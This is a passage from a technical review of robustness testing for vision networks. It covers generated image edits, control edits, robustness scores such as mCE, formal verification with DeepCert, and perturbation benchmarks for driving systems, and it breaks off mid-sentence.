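Mozumder and colleagues write that these colours consistently led to failures. This is an overstatement for blue, since the network behaved correctly behind almost nine in ten blue vehicles. The result for green is strong. Even if all ten edits of each picture had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent tests, the margin of error would be about 10 points. Why green matters is unclear. The network has presumably learned to accelerate at green lights and might be reacting to the colour, but this is a guess.

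An edit might also have broken the precondition, for example by pushing the vehicle into another lane. Mozumder and colleagues checked this with classifiers trained to recognise each precondition, which accepted 91.3% of the edited driving pictures on average. Since the classifiers are only 94.5% accurate, some of the remaining 8.7% were probably rejected wrongly. If the 8.7% rejection rate applied to every colour and, in the worst case, every rejected picture was also a failure, 31 of green's 39.7 points would remain but only 2.6 of blue's 11.3.

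The driving pictures are synthetic. The starting pictures come from image generators trained on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, using *RBT4DNN* (2025), an earlier method for testing networks against requirements. SEFAR's editor then modified these pictures, so each test image is two steps removed from the simulator data.

### Backgrounds and a change of output

Changing the whole background had much larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. With a new background, the network passed only 36.3% of the tests that required the car to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle was close in front. Two other requirements were that the car must not steer left when it is already in the leftmost lane, and must not steer left when a vehicle is beside it. The network passed 9.7% and 14.4% of those tests, respectively. But with a new background it never accelerated towards a vehicle in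 front, and it passed every test for three further requirements.

These results could arise if the network accelerates less and drifts slightly left whenever a picture is unfamiliar. It would then fail the green-light test and both steering tests but pass a test that only forbids accelerating, so its perfect score behind another vehicle would not be evidence of robustness. The steering results also depend on the threshold for steering left. A car on a straight road has a steering angle near zero, so a strict threshold would count a tiny drift as a failure.

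Narrower background changes caused far fewer errors. For the leftmost-lane requirement, lighting caused 29.1% of tests to fail, a traffic light pole 26.7%, and both together 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the weakness, but 51.3% is only slightly more than the 48% we would expect if the two changes acted independently (1 − 0.709 × 0.733). Green trucks also caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

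The green-light pictures also had the lowest precondition scores, down to 71.4% when the editor changed the density of trees. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples and concluded that the classifiers were too strict, because the road and surrounding objects had not changed. The green light is not always clearly visible even in the starting picture, they add, and a careful driver might not accelerate in that case either.

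### Dust storms and rocks

The Mars test starts from real greyscale photographs. Dust storms made a network miss big rocks, but changes to surface elements and a general instruction to change the weather caused no failures.

However, most of the general weather edits had produced strong winds. When SEFAR applied each kind of weather separately, strong winds and sun glare still caused no failures, but dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, or about 24 in 1,000. The general weather test had missed this weakness. A vision-language model judged that 99.7% of the edited Mars pictures still contained big rocks, so edits that removed the rocks can explain only a few of the 24 failures.

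A third case used a small NASA rover that has to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians on a campus. Precondition satisfaction was 95.5%. Changes at the middle level of the tree caused more failures than single fine changes.

Across all three cases, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. Except for weather on Mars, this average leaves out the combinations of requirement and feature that caused no failures at the top of the tree, so it overstates how often an arbitrary irrelevant change would cause an error.

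### Appearance and geometry in segmentation

Gen4Seg tests segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Yin and colleagues edited photographs from two standard collections to make the benchmarks Pascal-EA, with 20 classes, and COCO-EA, with many more. They scored 13 networks by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap score from *GAN Dissection* applied to predicted and true areas and averaged over classes. The table gives average scores in per cent.

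| Pictures | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Regenerated without a change | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Object colour changed | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Object material changed | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather changed | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style changed (such as a painting) | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Material changes do the most damage on Pascal-EA, where they lower the score by 28% relative to regenerated pictures. On COCO-EA they lower it by 11%, less than changes to weather (15%) or style (19%). Yin and colleagues' conclusion that material changes do the most damage to all models therefore doesn't hold on COCO-EA.

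Changing the material on Pascal-EA lowered the scores of the older convolutional networks by 40% on average. Transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of a picture directly, lost 30%. Open-vocabulary models, which accept any class name as text and were trained on far more data, lost 19%. The order was the same for style changes on COCO-EA, with losses of 25%, 20% and 14%. The groups differ in size and training data as well as design, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

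Shrinking or moving an object produced no such order. Networks of every type kept 94% to 99% of their score on Pascal-EA and 89% to 94% on COCO-EA. On COCO-EA, the more damaging of two degrees of shrinking lowered scores by 15% on average, more than a change of material did.

Yin and colleagues retrained one transformer with each of four common methods for varying the training pictures. Its score on changed materials fell from 61.5 to between 48.5 and 56.8, although its score on regenerated pictures rose. One of the methods, CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, helped with geometry, raising the score for the larger shift in position from 72.0 to 74.5.

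Gen4Seg's filtering can also discard some of the failures the benchmark is meant to reveal. To exclude badly drawn areas, Gen4Seg runs another segmentation network on each edited picture and ignores pixels where that network's loss is more than double, or less than half, its average for the class. Some of these pixels are artefacts, but others may be places where the edit exposed a real weakness. People also removed poor pictures by hand, including those with living subjects facing the camera, because diffusion models often distort faces. Someone testing how well a network segments pedestrians would need those pictures.

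### How many generated tests are valid

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call a test image valid if someone who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An edit that turns a 4 into a clear 9 therefore produces a valid image, even though it does not preserve the label.

By one standard, an unrealistic image of a dog is also valid, as long as people recognise the dog. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) is stricter and treats cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even when the object is recognisable. Gen4Seg's paintings and sketches would meet the first standard but perhaps not the second. The stricter standard seems right for a car's camera, since real roads don't look like paintings.

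Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on three classification tasks with 220 human assessors. One of the five alters activations in the first layers of an image generator. Automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time. That agreement is modest, because if the assessors had also accepted 84%, a validator that accepted every picture would have agreed with them 84% of the time.

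These validators compress a picture, rebuild it and reject it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. They train on the same data as the network under test, so they tend to reject pictures unlike that data. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators performed poorly on complex pictures, and on simple ones that differed from the training data but that people still accepted. Such a validator might well reject a valid picture of a dust storm because the training data contained no storms.

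The more recent study by Merabishvili and colleagues shows how much validity depends on the task. The two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 untruncated digits, compared with 23 of 25 pictures of clothing and 13 of 25 CIFAR-10 pictures. Edits to colour or weather should produce valid pictures more often, since they are not designed to reach the border between two classes.

*DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that combines diffusion and language models, did better. Human assessors found that only one of 300 pictures had lost its original class. In driving scenes, they judged that the road was preserved in 98.9% of cases, vehicles in all cases and pedestrians in 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is based on 11 of 13 pictures and excludes two on which the assessors disagreed. Counting those two as invalid lowers it to 73%. The sample is tiny, but a missing pedestrian is a serious error in a driving test. The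 HyperNet study treats uncertain cases more openly by reporting the share of "unsure" answers as a separate ambiguity score.

Most reported failures can be false even when most tests are valid. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits and 50 of them erase the pedestrian. A pedestrian detector correctly finds nobody in those 50 pictures, but each is counted as a failure. The detector also misses the pedestrian in 48 of the 950 valid pictures. The tests are 95% valid, but more than half of the 98 reported failures are false. When people can check only a few hundred pictures, they should check the failures first.

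### Edits that alter the answer or something else

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, needed sequences of pictures in which one attribute changes gradually, to compare with their mathematical guarantees. But older generators made unrealistic pictures of objects outside their training data, and diffusion editors such as InstructPix2Pix often left visible artefacts or turned the object into a different one.

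Yang and colleagues switched to large models that handle both text and images, but still discarded results by hand when the object's identity had changed or the edit had failed. Ordering real photographs by attribute did not solve the problem, because the photographs also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues conclude that creating a fully controlled set of such images remains a challenge.

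One of their sequences turns a triangular samosa into a round one. Shape helps distinguish a samosa from a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, so the correct answer may change at some point even if the editor does exactly what the tester asked. Repainting a van does not create this problem. A tester can reduce it by choosing attributes unrelated to the class, but this rules out some of the most interesting changes to shape.

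An edit can also change attributes it was not meant to change. Yin and colleagues note that changing an object's material to wood may turn it brown, so a failure on a wooden bus could come from the colour. In their benchmark, this can explain only a little of the drop, because colour edits lower the score on Pascal-EA by 3% and material edits lower it by 28%.

### Control edits

If a network fails on a van that an editing program has turned green, the cause could be the color or some trace of the editing, such as a blurred edge. To help separate the two, the tester also runs the network on a control edit, in which the same program regenerates the same region of the same photograph without changing the concept.

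Suppose she does this for 1,000 photographs. The network fails on 150 of the green versions and 60 of the controls, including 50 photographs where it fails on both. That leaves 100 photographs where it fails only on the green version and 10 where it fails only on the control. The net effect of the colour is therefore 90 in 1,000, or 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Without the control, she would have reported the effect as 15%.

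The regenerated pictures in the segmentation benchmark are a control of this kind. Yin and colleagues added noise to each photograph, then removed it using the original description. This lowered the average score by only 1.2 points on Pascal-EA and 0.7 on COCO-EA, so regeneration itself explains little of the drop in score when material or style is edited.

However, this control may change the image too little, because the original description guides the model back towards the starting picture, while a new one guides it away and gives it more chances to make mistakes. A stricter control would make a change of similar size that should not matter, such as a slightly different shade of the same colour. Yin and colleagues compare the geometry results only with the original photographs, so those results have no control. They could create one by cutting out each object and pasting it back in the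 same place, with the same repainting around its edge.

SEFAR has no unchanged control either, but related edits can partly replace it. The same editor painted vehicles green and blue. If both edits left similar artefacts, those artefacts can account for at most 11.3 points of the 39.7% failure rate for green, leaving about 28 points for the colour. On Mars, strong winds and sun glare caused no failures, so redrawing the image alone probably does not explain the failures in dust storms.

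The same reasoning is weaker for the driving backgrounds, because the narrower edits did much less harm but may also have redrawn less of the picture. A control would have to regenerate the entire background, with the same kinds of trees and buildings in the same places, and measure how much the steering and acceleration change.

Testers can also repeat an edit with a different program, which is unlikely to leave the same artefacts, or reverse it by painting the green van white again. If the network recovers after the reversal, artefacts are an unlikely cause of its error, because the picture has now been through the editor twice.

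Yin and colleagues recommend checking results from edited pictures against real ones. For the green vehicles, that check should be fairly easy because the driving network was trained on data from the CARLA simulator. A tester can render the same street in CARLA twice, once with a white van and once with a green one, without an image editor.

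## Turning test results into a robustness score or a guarantee

Testing one network on 50,000 pictures with 15 kinds of change at five strengths produces 3.75 million right or wrong answers. Testers summarize these in a few numbers, and how they do so can affect which of two networks looks more robust.

### Five scores

In the table, E(c, s) is the share of pictures that a network gets wrong under change c at severity s, and "ref" marks the errors of a reference network.

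| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at one severity | 1 − E(c, s) | How often is the network right under this change at this strength? |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | Average over c of Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_ref(c, s) | How many errors does it make compared with the reference? |
| Relative mCE | Average over c of Σₛ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_ref(c, s) − E_ref(clean)] | How much accuracy does it lose compared with the reference? |
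| Neighbour accuracy | Correct answers on a picture and m variants of it, divided by m + 1 | How dependable is the network around this picture? |
| Smallest failing change | Smallest ε for which f(t(x, ε)) ≠ y | How strong must the change be before this picture fails? |

Reporting accuracy at each severity loses the least information. In the Fourier study, the ordinary network's accuracy in fog averaged 90.0% but fell to 74.3% in the heaviest fog. Recording the smallest change that makes each picture fail gives much the same information if a picture that fails at one strength also fails at every greater strength. Accuracy at ε is then the share of pictures that have not failed by ε. The magnitude curves of Dunn and colleagues show the same kind of result, but plot the share of pictures that fool the network.

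### Corruption error and its reference

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced mean corruption error along with ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the Common Corruptions filters. The 15 filters cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each filter by those of AlexNet, a much older classifier.

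Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each filter counts. AlexNet's error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). Reducing error by one percentage point therefore improves the brightness score about 1.6 times as much as the noise score.

The results for four networks, in per cent, show how much the choice of score matters:

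| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 has a lower error rate than DenseNet-121 on unaltered images but a higher mean corruption error (mCE). Its mCE is much lower than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE, which measures how much error rises when images are corrupted, is higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

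That conclusion assumes that lost accuracy is the right measure. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's corruption error of 80 corresponds to an actual error of about 71%, a rise of 47 points from its clean error. AlexNet's error rises by only 45 points, to 89%, partly because it starts at 43.5% and has less accuracy to lose. A driver would still prefer ResNet-50 because it is wrong less often. Relative mCE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a design resists noise or is just more accurate in general.

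Papers also use the same names for different formulas. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of pathology slides, "corruption error" is a plain average with no reference network, and the "relative" version divides that average by the clean error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and mCE, and notes that papers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. Two published mCE scores may therefore not be comparable.

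*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) argues against scoring a network relative to a reference, because a score for comparing designs should depend only on the network under test. A reference makes more sense when a developer wants to know whether a training method helped, because the same network trained without that method is the obvious comparison.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure stability, using short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames that the network labels differently. For ResNet-18 on pictures that gradually change size, it was 15.6%. This score needs no labels, but a network that gives every picture the same label would have a perfect flip probability of zero.

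### Robustness around one picture

An average over a test set does not show how errors are distributed. Suppose two networks are both right on 75% of all altered pictures. The first may be right on 75% of the variants of every picture, while the second is right on every variant of 75% of the pictures and wrong on every variant of the rest. The second network's failures are easier to investigate because they are confined to a quarter of the pictures.

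Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) measured this with neighbour accuracy in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They made 50 variants of each picture by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to three pixels in each direction. They called a picture weak if its neighbour accuracy was below 0.75. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test pictures were weak, and 20% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.5.

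A network's robustness on a picture seems to depend partly on the picture itself. Between any two of the three networks tested on CIFAR-10, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of pictures, so many pictures that are weak for one network would still be weak if it were replaced.

They also applied the score to steering, adding rain to half of the variants and fog to the other half. A prediction counted as correct if the steering angle stayed within a set tolerance. Of the pictures that the networks handled correctly before the change, 45.8% were weak.

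The threshold makes these figures look more exact than they are. With 50 variants, a picture whose true neighbour accuracy is 0.75 can easily score from 0.63 to 0.87, so many pictures near the threshold could change category in a second run. Zhong and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work.

The method can also flag weak pictures without labels, by checking whether the network's answers vary across 15 variants of each picture. For one CIFAR-10 network, it flagged 4,971 test pictures, of which 4,714 were weak. It cannot catch a picture whose variants all receive the same wrong answer, but such pictures must have been uncommon in this test because there were so few errors overall.

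### Two networks that swap places

The invented example below tests networks A and B on a coarse change, which alters an object's shape, and a fine change, which adds grain. The figures are error rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the average after dividing each error by the reference network's error.

| | A | B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse change | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Fine change | 16 | 40 | 80 |
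| Plain average | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Average relative to reference | 60 | 55 | 100 |

A does better on the plain average, and B does better on the relative one. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do for the division, but the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. If the reference network instead gets 80% wrong on the coarse change and 40% on the fine one, A's relative average is 45 and B's is 65, so A does better on both averages.

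The separate rows are more useful than either average. A makes fewer errors overall than B if less than 60% of the input changes in actual use are coarse, and more if the share is higher. A developer who knows the likely mix can work out from the two rows whether A or B will make fewer errors, but not from the averages of 28 and 32.

The results of Dunn and colleagues show that an average can hide a loss of robustness to coarse changes. The mean of the magnitudes for the first, middle and last layers is about 34 for the ordinary ResNet50 and 65 for the L2-trained version. Those figures alone would suggest that adversarial training nearly doubled robustness, but under coarse changes the trained network failed at about a third of the magnitude at which the ordinary one did. Layers with large magnitudes also dominate the average.

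It is still reasonable to want a single figure. A company has to choose one network, and a developer with 20 separate results can advertise the three that look best. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardized their filters and formula partly to prevent such selective reporting. A single figure also makes it easy to track progress over several years.

But a good overall score on one benchmark does not guarantee good results on others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports an mCE of 22.0% on ImageNet-C for a very large network that had adapted itself to the test images. After similar adaptation, the same network still mislabelled 51.5% of sketches. Across the networks in that study, the rank correlation between results on ImageNet-C and results on a collection of sketches, paintings and other styles was only 0.54.

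The sensible compromise is to fix the weights before testing and publish the result at each granularity beside the total. For a safety requirement, a separate limit at each granularity is better than a limit on the average. In the invented example, A would pass a 30% limit on average error because its average is 28%, even though it gets 40% wrong under coarse changes.

### Wrong labels in the score

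The scores that count errors all depend on the changed picture keeping its original label. If a network misclassifies 90 of 100 changed pictures, but human judges find that only 80% of those 90 still show the original class, then 72 of the failures are valid and 18 are false.

A share p measured on n pictures has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 100, the interval runs from 63% to 81%. If the tester generated many more pictures in the same way, the share that exposed a real fault would probably lie in that range.

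This differs from the network's failure rate on valid pictures, which also depends on the ten pictures it classified "correctly". If all ten kept their class, there are 82 valid pictures and the failure rate is 72/82, or 88%, with an interval from 81% to 95%. If only eight did, the rate is 72/80, or 90%, the same as before correction, because label errors cancel out when they are equally common among failures and successes. Judges who look only at the failures can therefore count real faults but cannot tell whether the uncorrected failure rate is too high.

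Generating more pictures does not make up for too few judgments. Suppose a program reports 9,000 failures in 10,000 tests and judges check a random 90 of those failures. If 72 are valid, the share is 80% with a margin of about 8 points, so the true number of valid failures could be between about 6,500 and 7,900. This margin assumes that the judges are right and the pictures are independent. A tester learns less from ten edits of one photograph than from edits of ten different photographs.

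### Foundation models scored without labels

A vision foundation model turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification or depth estimation. Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an ordinary edit to a picture moves its embedding in CLIP and DINOv2, a measurement that requires no labels.

They scale every embedding to length 1 and apply one kind of edit to a picture over a range of strengths. They then compute three metrics, for which a higher value means less robustness:

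- The cosine metric is (1 − c)/2, where c is the smallest cosine similarity between any two of the embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.
- The Euclidean metric is half the largest distance between any two embeddings.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues want such a metric to have five properties:

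1. It always lies between 0 and 1.
2. It never falls when the range of strengths grows.
3. It is 0 when the edit leaves the embedding unchanged.
4. It is 1 when some of the edited embeddings add up to zero, as they do if they point evenly in all directions.
5. It stays the same if someone rotates the whole embedding space.

Only DivergenceRadius has all five properties. For example, three unit-length embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so their score should be 1. The cosine metric gives 0.75 and the Euclidean metric gives 0.87, while DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings, gives exactly 1.

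This advantage is slight in practice. Liu and colleagues note that none of their edits came near the case in the fourth property. The Euclidean metric is always the square root of the cosine metric, so the two rank edits identically. When only two embeddings determine the smallest ball, its radius equals the Euclidean metric.

The six models were four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. Among the CLIP models, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size under all nine edits. Larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more robust than the smaller one.

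Neither family was better on every edit. For models of the same design and size, DINOv2 had a lower average radius than CLIP under compression (0.038 against 0.084), but a higher one under defocus (0.146 against 0.108). DINOv2 did better on six of the nine edits, so an average over edits would again hide these differences.

Radii are also hard to compare between models. A shift of 0.05 might carry a picture into another class in a model that places all pictures close together, but might be harmless in a model that spreads them out. None of the five properties rules this out. A model that gave every picture the same embedding would have a perfect score of zero on all three metrics but would be useless.

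Accuracy is therefore still needed as a check. Liu and colleagues found that, for each classifier they tested, accuracy on edited pictures fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. They fitted the line on half the pictures and predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. Fitting the line requires labels, but a developer could then use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures if the edits are similar.

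The radius and the drop in accuracy match less closely than the paper suggests. It reports that defocus caused both the largest radius and the largest drop in accuracy for two models, but its results for CLIP on ImageNet show a larger drop under frosted-glass blur (9.4 points) than under defocus (8.3). The text also gives a 3.3-point drop for one food-image classifier under frost, while the table lists 9.1.

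### Searching for the failure level with DeepCert

All these scores rest on the strengths that a tester happened to try. A guarantee covers every strength in a range, including those between the tests. DeepCert, by Paterson and colleagues, offers both approaches for changes that depend on a single strength ε between 0 and 1. Its three encodings, for a pixel value x, are:

- Haze: x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze.
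- Contrast: x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.
- Blur: x′ is a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, with weights from a bell curve whose width is proportional to ε.

The haze formula is the flat one, where ε is the share of its own light that each pixel loses. The contrast formula makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter. At ε = 0.5, it changes a pixel value of 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

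DeepCert uses a binary search to find the perturbation level ε at which a classifier fails. It first tries ε = 0.5, then 0.25 if the classifier's answer is wrong or 0.75 if it is right. It keeps halving the interval until the width is below 0.002, which takes nine halvings.

Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on small pictures of seven German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear pictures scored 98.8%, but at a haze strength of about 0.7 it fell behind a network that had scored 98.4% on clear pictures. The second network also did better when the contrast changed. A simpler network handled haze fairly well but did poorly on contrast. They suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between networks as the haze thickens.

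A network can get a high robustness score without recognising what is in the image. The two best networks labelled the 50 km/h sign correctly at nearly every level of haze because both also label a blank, haze-coloured rectangle "50 km/h". Their answer therefore still counted as correct after the sign had disappeared.

### Proof over a range of strengths

For a formal guarantee, DeepCert uses Marabou, a program that looks for a solution to a set of constraints. For haze up to a level p, the constraints are:

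1. The input is the original picture with haze of strength ε.
2. ε lies between 0 and p.
3. The outputs are those the network computes from that input.
4. Some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

If Marabou proves that no ε satisfies all four conditions, the network gives the right answer at every haze level from 0 to p. If it finds a solution, that solution is a picture the network gets wrong.

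The method works because a network built from ReLU steps is a linear formula once we know which steps output zero. Fifty steps have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns of zero and nonzero outputs, and each further step doubles the number. The solver can rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but large networks remain very hard to verify.

Paterson and colleagues applied formal verification only to haze and only to their smallest networks. These networks correctly classified 82% and 85% of the traffic signs but less than half of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85% for their best CIFAR-10 network. Each experiment used 30 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantees therefore apply to networks that would be unsuitable for a car.

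Haze is also a favourable case for a guarantee because, as ε grows, the image moves along a straight line from the original to a single uniform colour. The contrast and blur formulas are not linear in ε, which is probably why they were only tested and have no guarantee.

For all 30 traffic signs, proof and testing gave the same failure level. On CIFAR-10 the results differed for one picture, of a truck. The network first failed at ε = 0.0723, where it classified the truck as an automobile. It was right again at 0.18 and then failed at 0.365. The network was wrong at 0.5 and apparently right at 0.25, so the binary search never tested haze below 0.25 and reported 0.365 as the failure level.

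Paterson and colleagues correctly conclude that guarantees require formal verification. But testing every hundredth from 0 to 1 would also have exposed this failure in 100 runs of the network, and that method works for networks of any size.

Their verified results include cases where the robustness ranking of two networks reverses between pixel changes and haze. For one 70 km/h sign, the smallest harmful change to pixel values was 0.002 in the L-infinity norm for network 1A and 0.006 for 1B, which makes 1B look more robust. Yet 1A withstood haze up to 0.623 and 1B only up to 0.525. For another sign, both networks had an L-infinity value of 0.002, but their haze limits were 0.451 and 0.225. That tie may be due to rounding, since 0.002 is about the width at which the search stops.

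### Certifying a change described in words

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed robustness certificates for image changes that can't be written as a formula on pixels, such as making a dumpling more triangular. Their method applies to CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases like "a photo of a gyoza".

The tester writes two phrases that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part inside the plane and a remainder, then rotates the first part towards the second phrase by an angle φ and leaves the remainder alone. The lead of the current class over any rival then has the form

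m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are known numbers. The answer can change only where some m(φ) is zero, and solving for those angles is easy. With invented values of A = 0.02, B = −0.03 and C = 0.01, the current class leads that rival from 0 degrees until about 50.

In one example, the model classifies a photograph of a gyoza as "gyoza" over the first 77% of the path to "triangular", and then as "samosa". The calculation is exact and as easy for a huge model as for a small one, because it runs the image network only once, on the original picture. DeepCert has to analyse the whole network, which limits how large the network can be.

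The drawback is that the certificate covers a path through embeddings, and the calculation uses no altered pictures. Relating the path to pictures requires assuming that cosine similarity to a phrase measures how strongly a picture has the attribute, and that the embeddings of a matching picture and phrase are never more than some distance δ apart. Given δ, the method certifies only those angles where an error of that size could not eliminate the lead.

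Yang and colleagues let the user choose δ and did not measure it, since that would require further annotation. They sampled random embeddings within δ of the path and found that answers on the certified stretches almost never changed. This checks the mathematics, but not how far real pictures lie from the path.

Their comparison with picture sequences is more informative. They fitted a second path to the embeddings of gradually changing pictures, then compared the share of each path on which the answer stayed the same. With generated pictures of pets, flowers and food, the average difference was between 0 and 10 percentage points. It was larger for some real photographs, reaching 27 points for aircraft seen from different angles.

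Some of this agreement is weak evidence because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a difference of zero can mean that the answer never changed on the reference path. They also used the model under test to order the real photographs, so the reference was not independent of it. The alternative, a straight line between the embeddings of two pictures, usually did worse than the text-based path, but it did better for aircraft backgrounds (13.0 against 14.9 points).

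### Changes outside the encoding

A guarantee over an encoded change covers only that change, on the pictures the tester verified. A proof for white haze up to 0.6 does not cover grey haze at 0.1, haze that thickens with distance, white haze combined with a slight blur, or a new photograph of the same sign. If a network passes on all 30 of 30 randomly chosen pictures, the rule for failure-free runs lets the tester claim, with 95% confidence, only that it would fail on fewer than about one in ten.

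A tester can add encodings for more kinds of perturbation, but each one covers only the changes its formula can produce. Combining two changes requires a separate proof in which both strengths can vary. Changes to an object's shape are even harder to encode, because the tester has to use either a generator, which may leave out the shapes that matter, or a path through embeddings, which may not correspond to any image.

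The 70 km/h sign shows how small a change outside the guarantee can be and still cause an error. Verification with Marabou showed that network 1A classifies the sign correctly in any white or coloured haze of the chosen shade up to a strength of 0.62, at which more than half of the picture's own light is gone. Without haze, the same network fails after a change of 0.002 to each pixel value, about half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

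## Perturbation tests of driving systems, from recorded images to the road

Unlike an image classifier, a steering network affects its own later inputs, because turning the car changes what the camera sees. An offline test runs the network on recorded data, so its output does not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated vehicle. Offline tests require far fewer resources, so it matters whether they find the same weaknesses as closed-loop tests.

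### DeepTest and DeepRoad

DeepTest and DeepRoad, two tools from 2018, checked whether a network's steering stays consistent when the weather in a picture changes. This avoids the test oracle problem, because testers do not need to know the ideal steering angle for a wet bend. Rain does not move the bend, so the angle should stay close to the one the network chose for the dry picture. If a network steers 5 degrees left in the dry picture and the tester tolerates a difference of 2 degrees, steering 6 degrees left in the rain passes and 9 degrees fails. Because the check measures only consistency, a network that steers into the kerb in both pictures also passes.

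DeepTest used hand-written image changes, including rain, fog, rotation and shear, while DeepRoad generated altered scenes with a generative adversarial network. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) object in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* that rotation and shear do not correspond to realistic driving scenes. The objection is fair for large angles, but a slightly misaligned camera does record tilted images.

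### A benchmark in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier papers and kept 32 for their benchmark. They increased the strength of each until they could no longer understand the scene, then set the maximum one level lower. They divided the range up to that maximum into five equal steps.

One of the two systems tested, SegFormer, is a segmentation network that labelled computer-generated street scenes offline. The other, DAVE-2, is a small network that turns a camera picture directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove in closed loop in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, the latter of which models a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. In each simulator, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five strengths of each perturbation, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation. Without perturbations, it completed every road.

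| Perturbation | Segmentation overlap (0.66 if unaltered) | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture, did the most damage to segmentation and almost none to driving. Snow did the reverse in Udacity. These results are weak evidence about offline tests in general, because the two tasks used different networks, SegFormer for segmentation and DAVE-2 for driving.

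The results also differ between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the physics is the cause, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the car directly. But they also trained DAVE-2 separately in each simulator, so the columns show results for two different networks. A test that measured only steering would have missed all 27 failures under stronger colours in Donkey Car, because they were timeouts, meaning that the car had not finished within 200 seconds.

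The researchers then trained both systems further on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather not included in the training. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. In Udacity, DAVE-2's completion rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow.

In the largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark, overcast sky, the 5% is probably a misprint. The same row lists seven failures before the extra training, and every other row fits a total of 14 roads, so the figure should be 50%.

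Part of the improvement may come from new scenes in the extra training rather than from the perturbations. The training added two new roads for DAVE-2 and a new street scene for SegFormer, and both systems also improved in clear weather. Training on the same scenes without perturbations would have separated the two effects. DAVE-2's driving also became less smooth, with its measure of sideways jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

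### From recordings to a full-size car

In July 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues extended this work to a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They took 72 perturbations through three stages:

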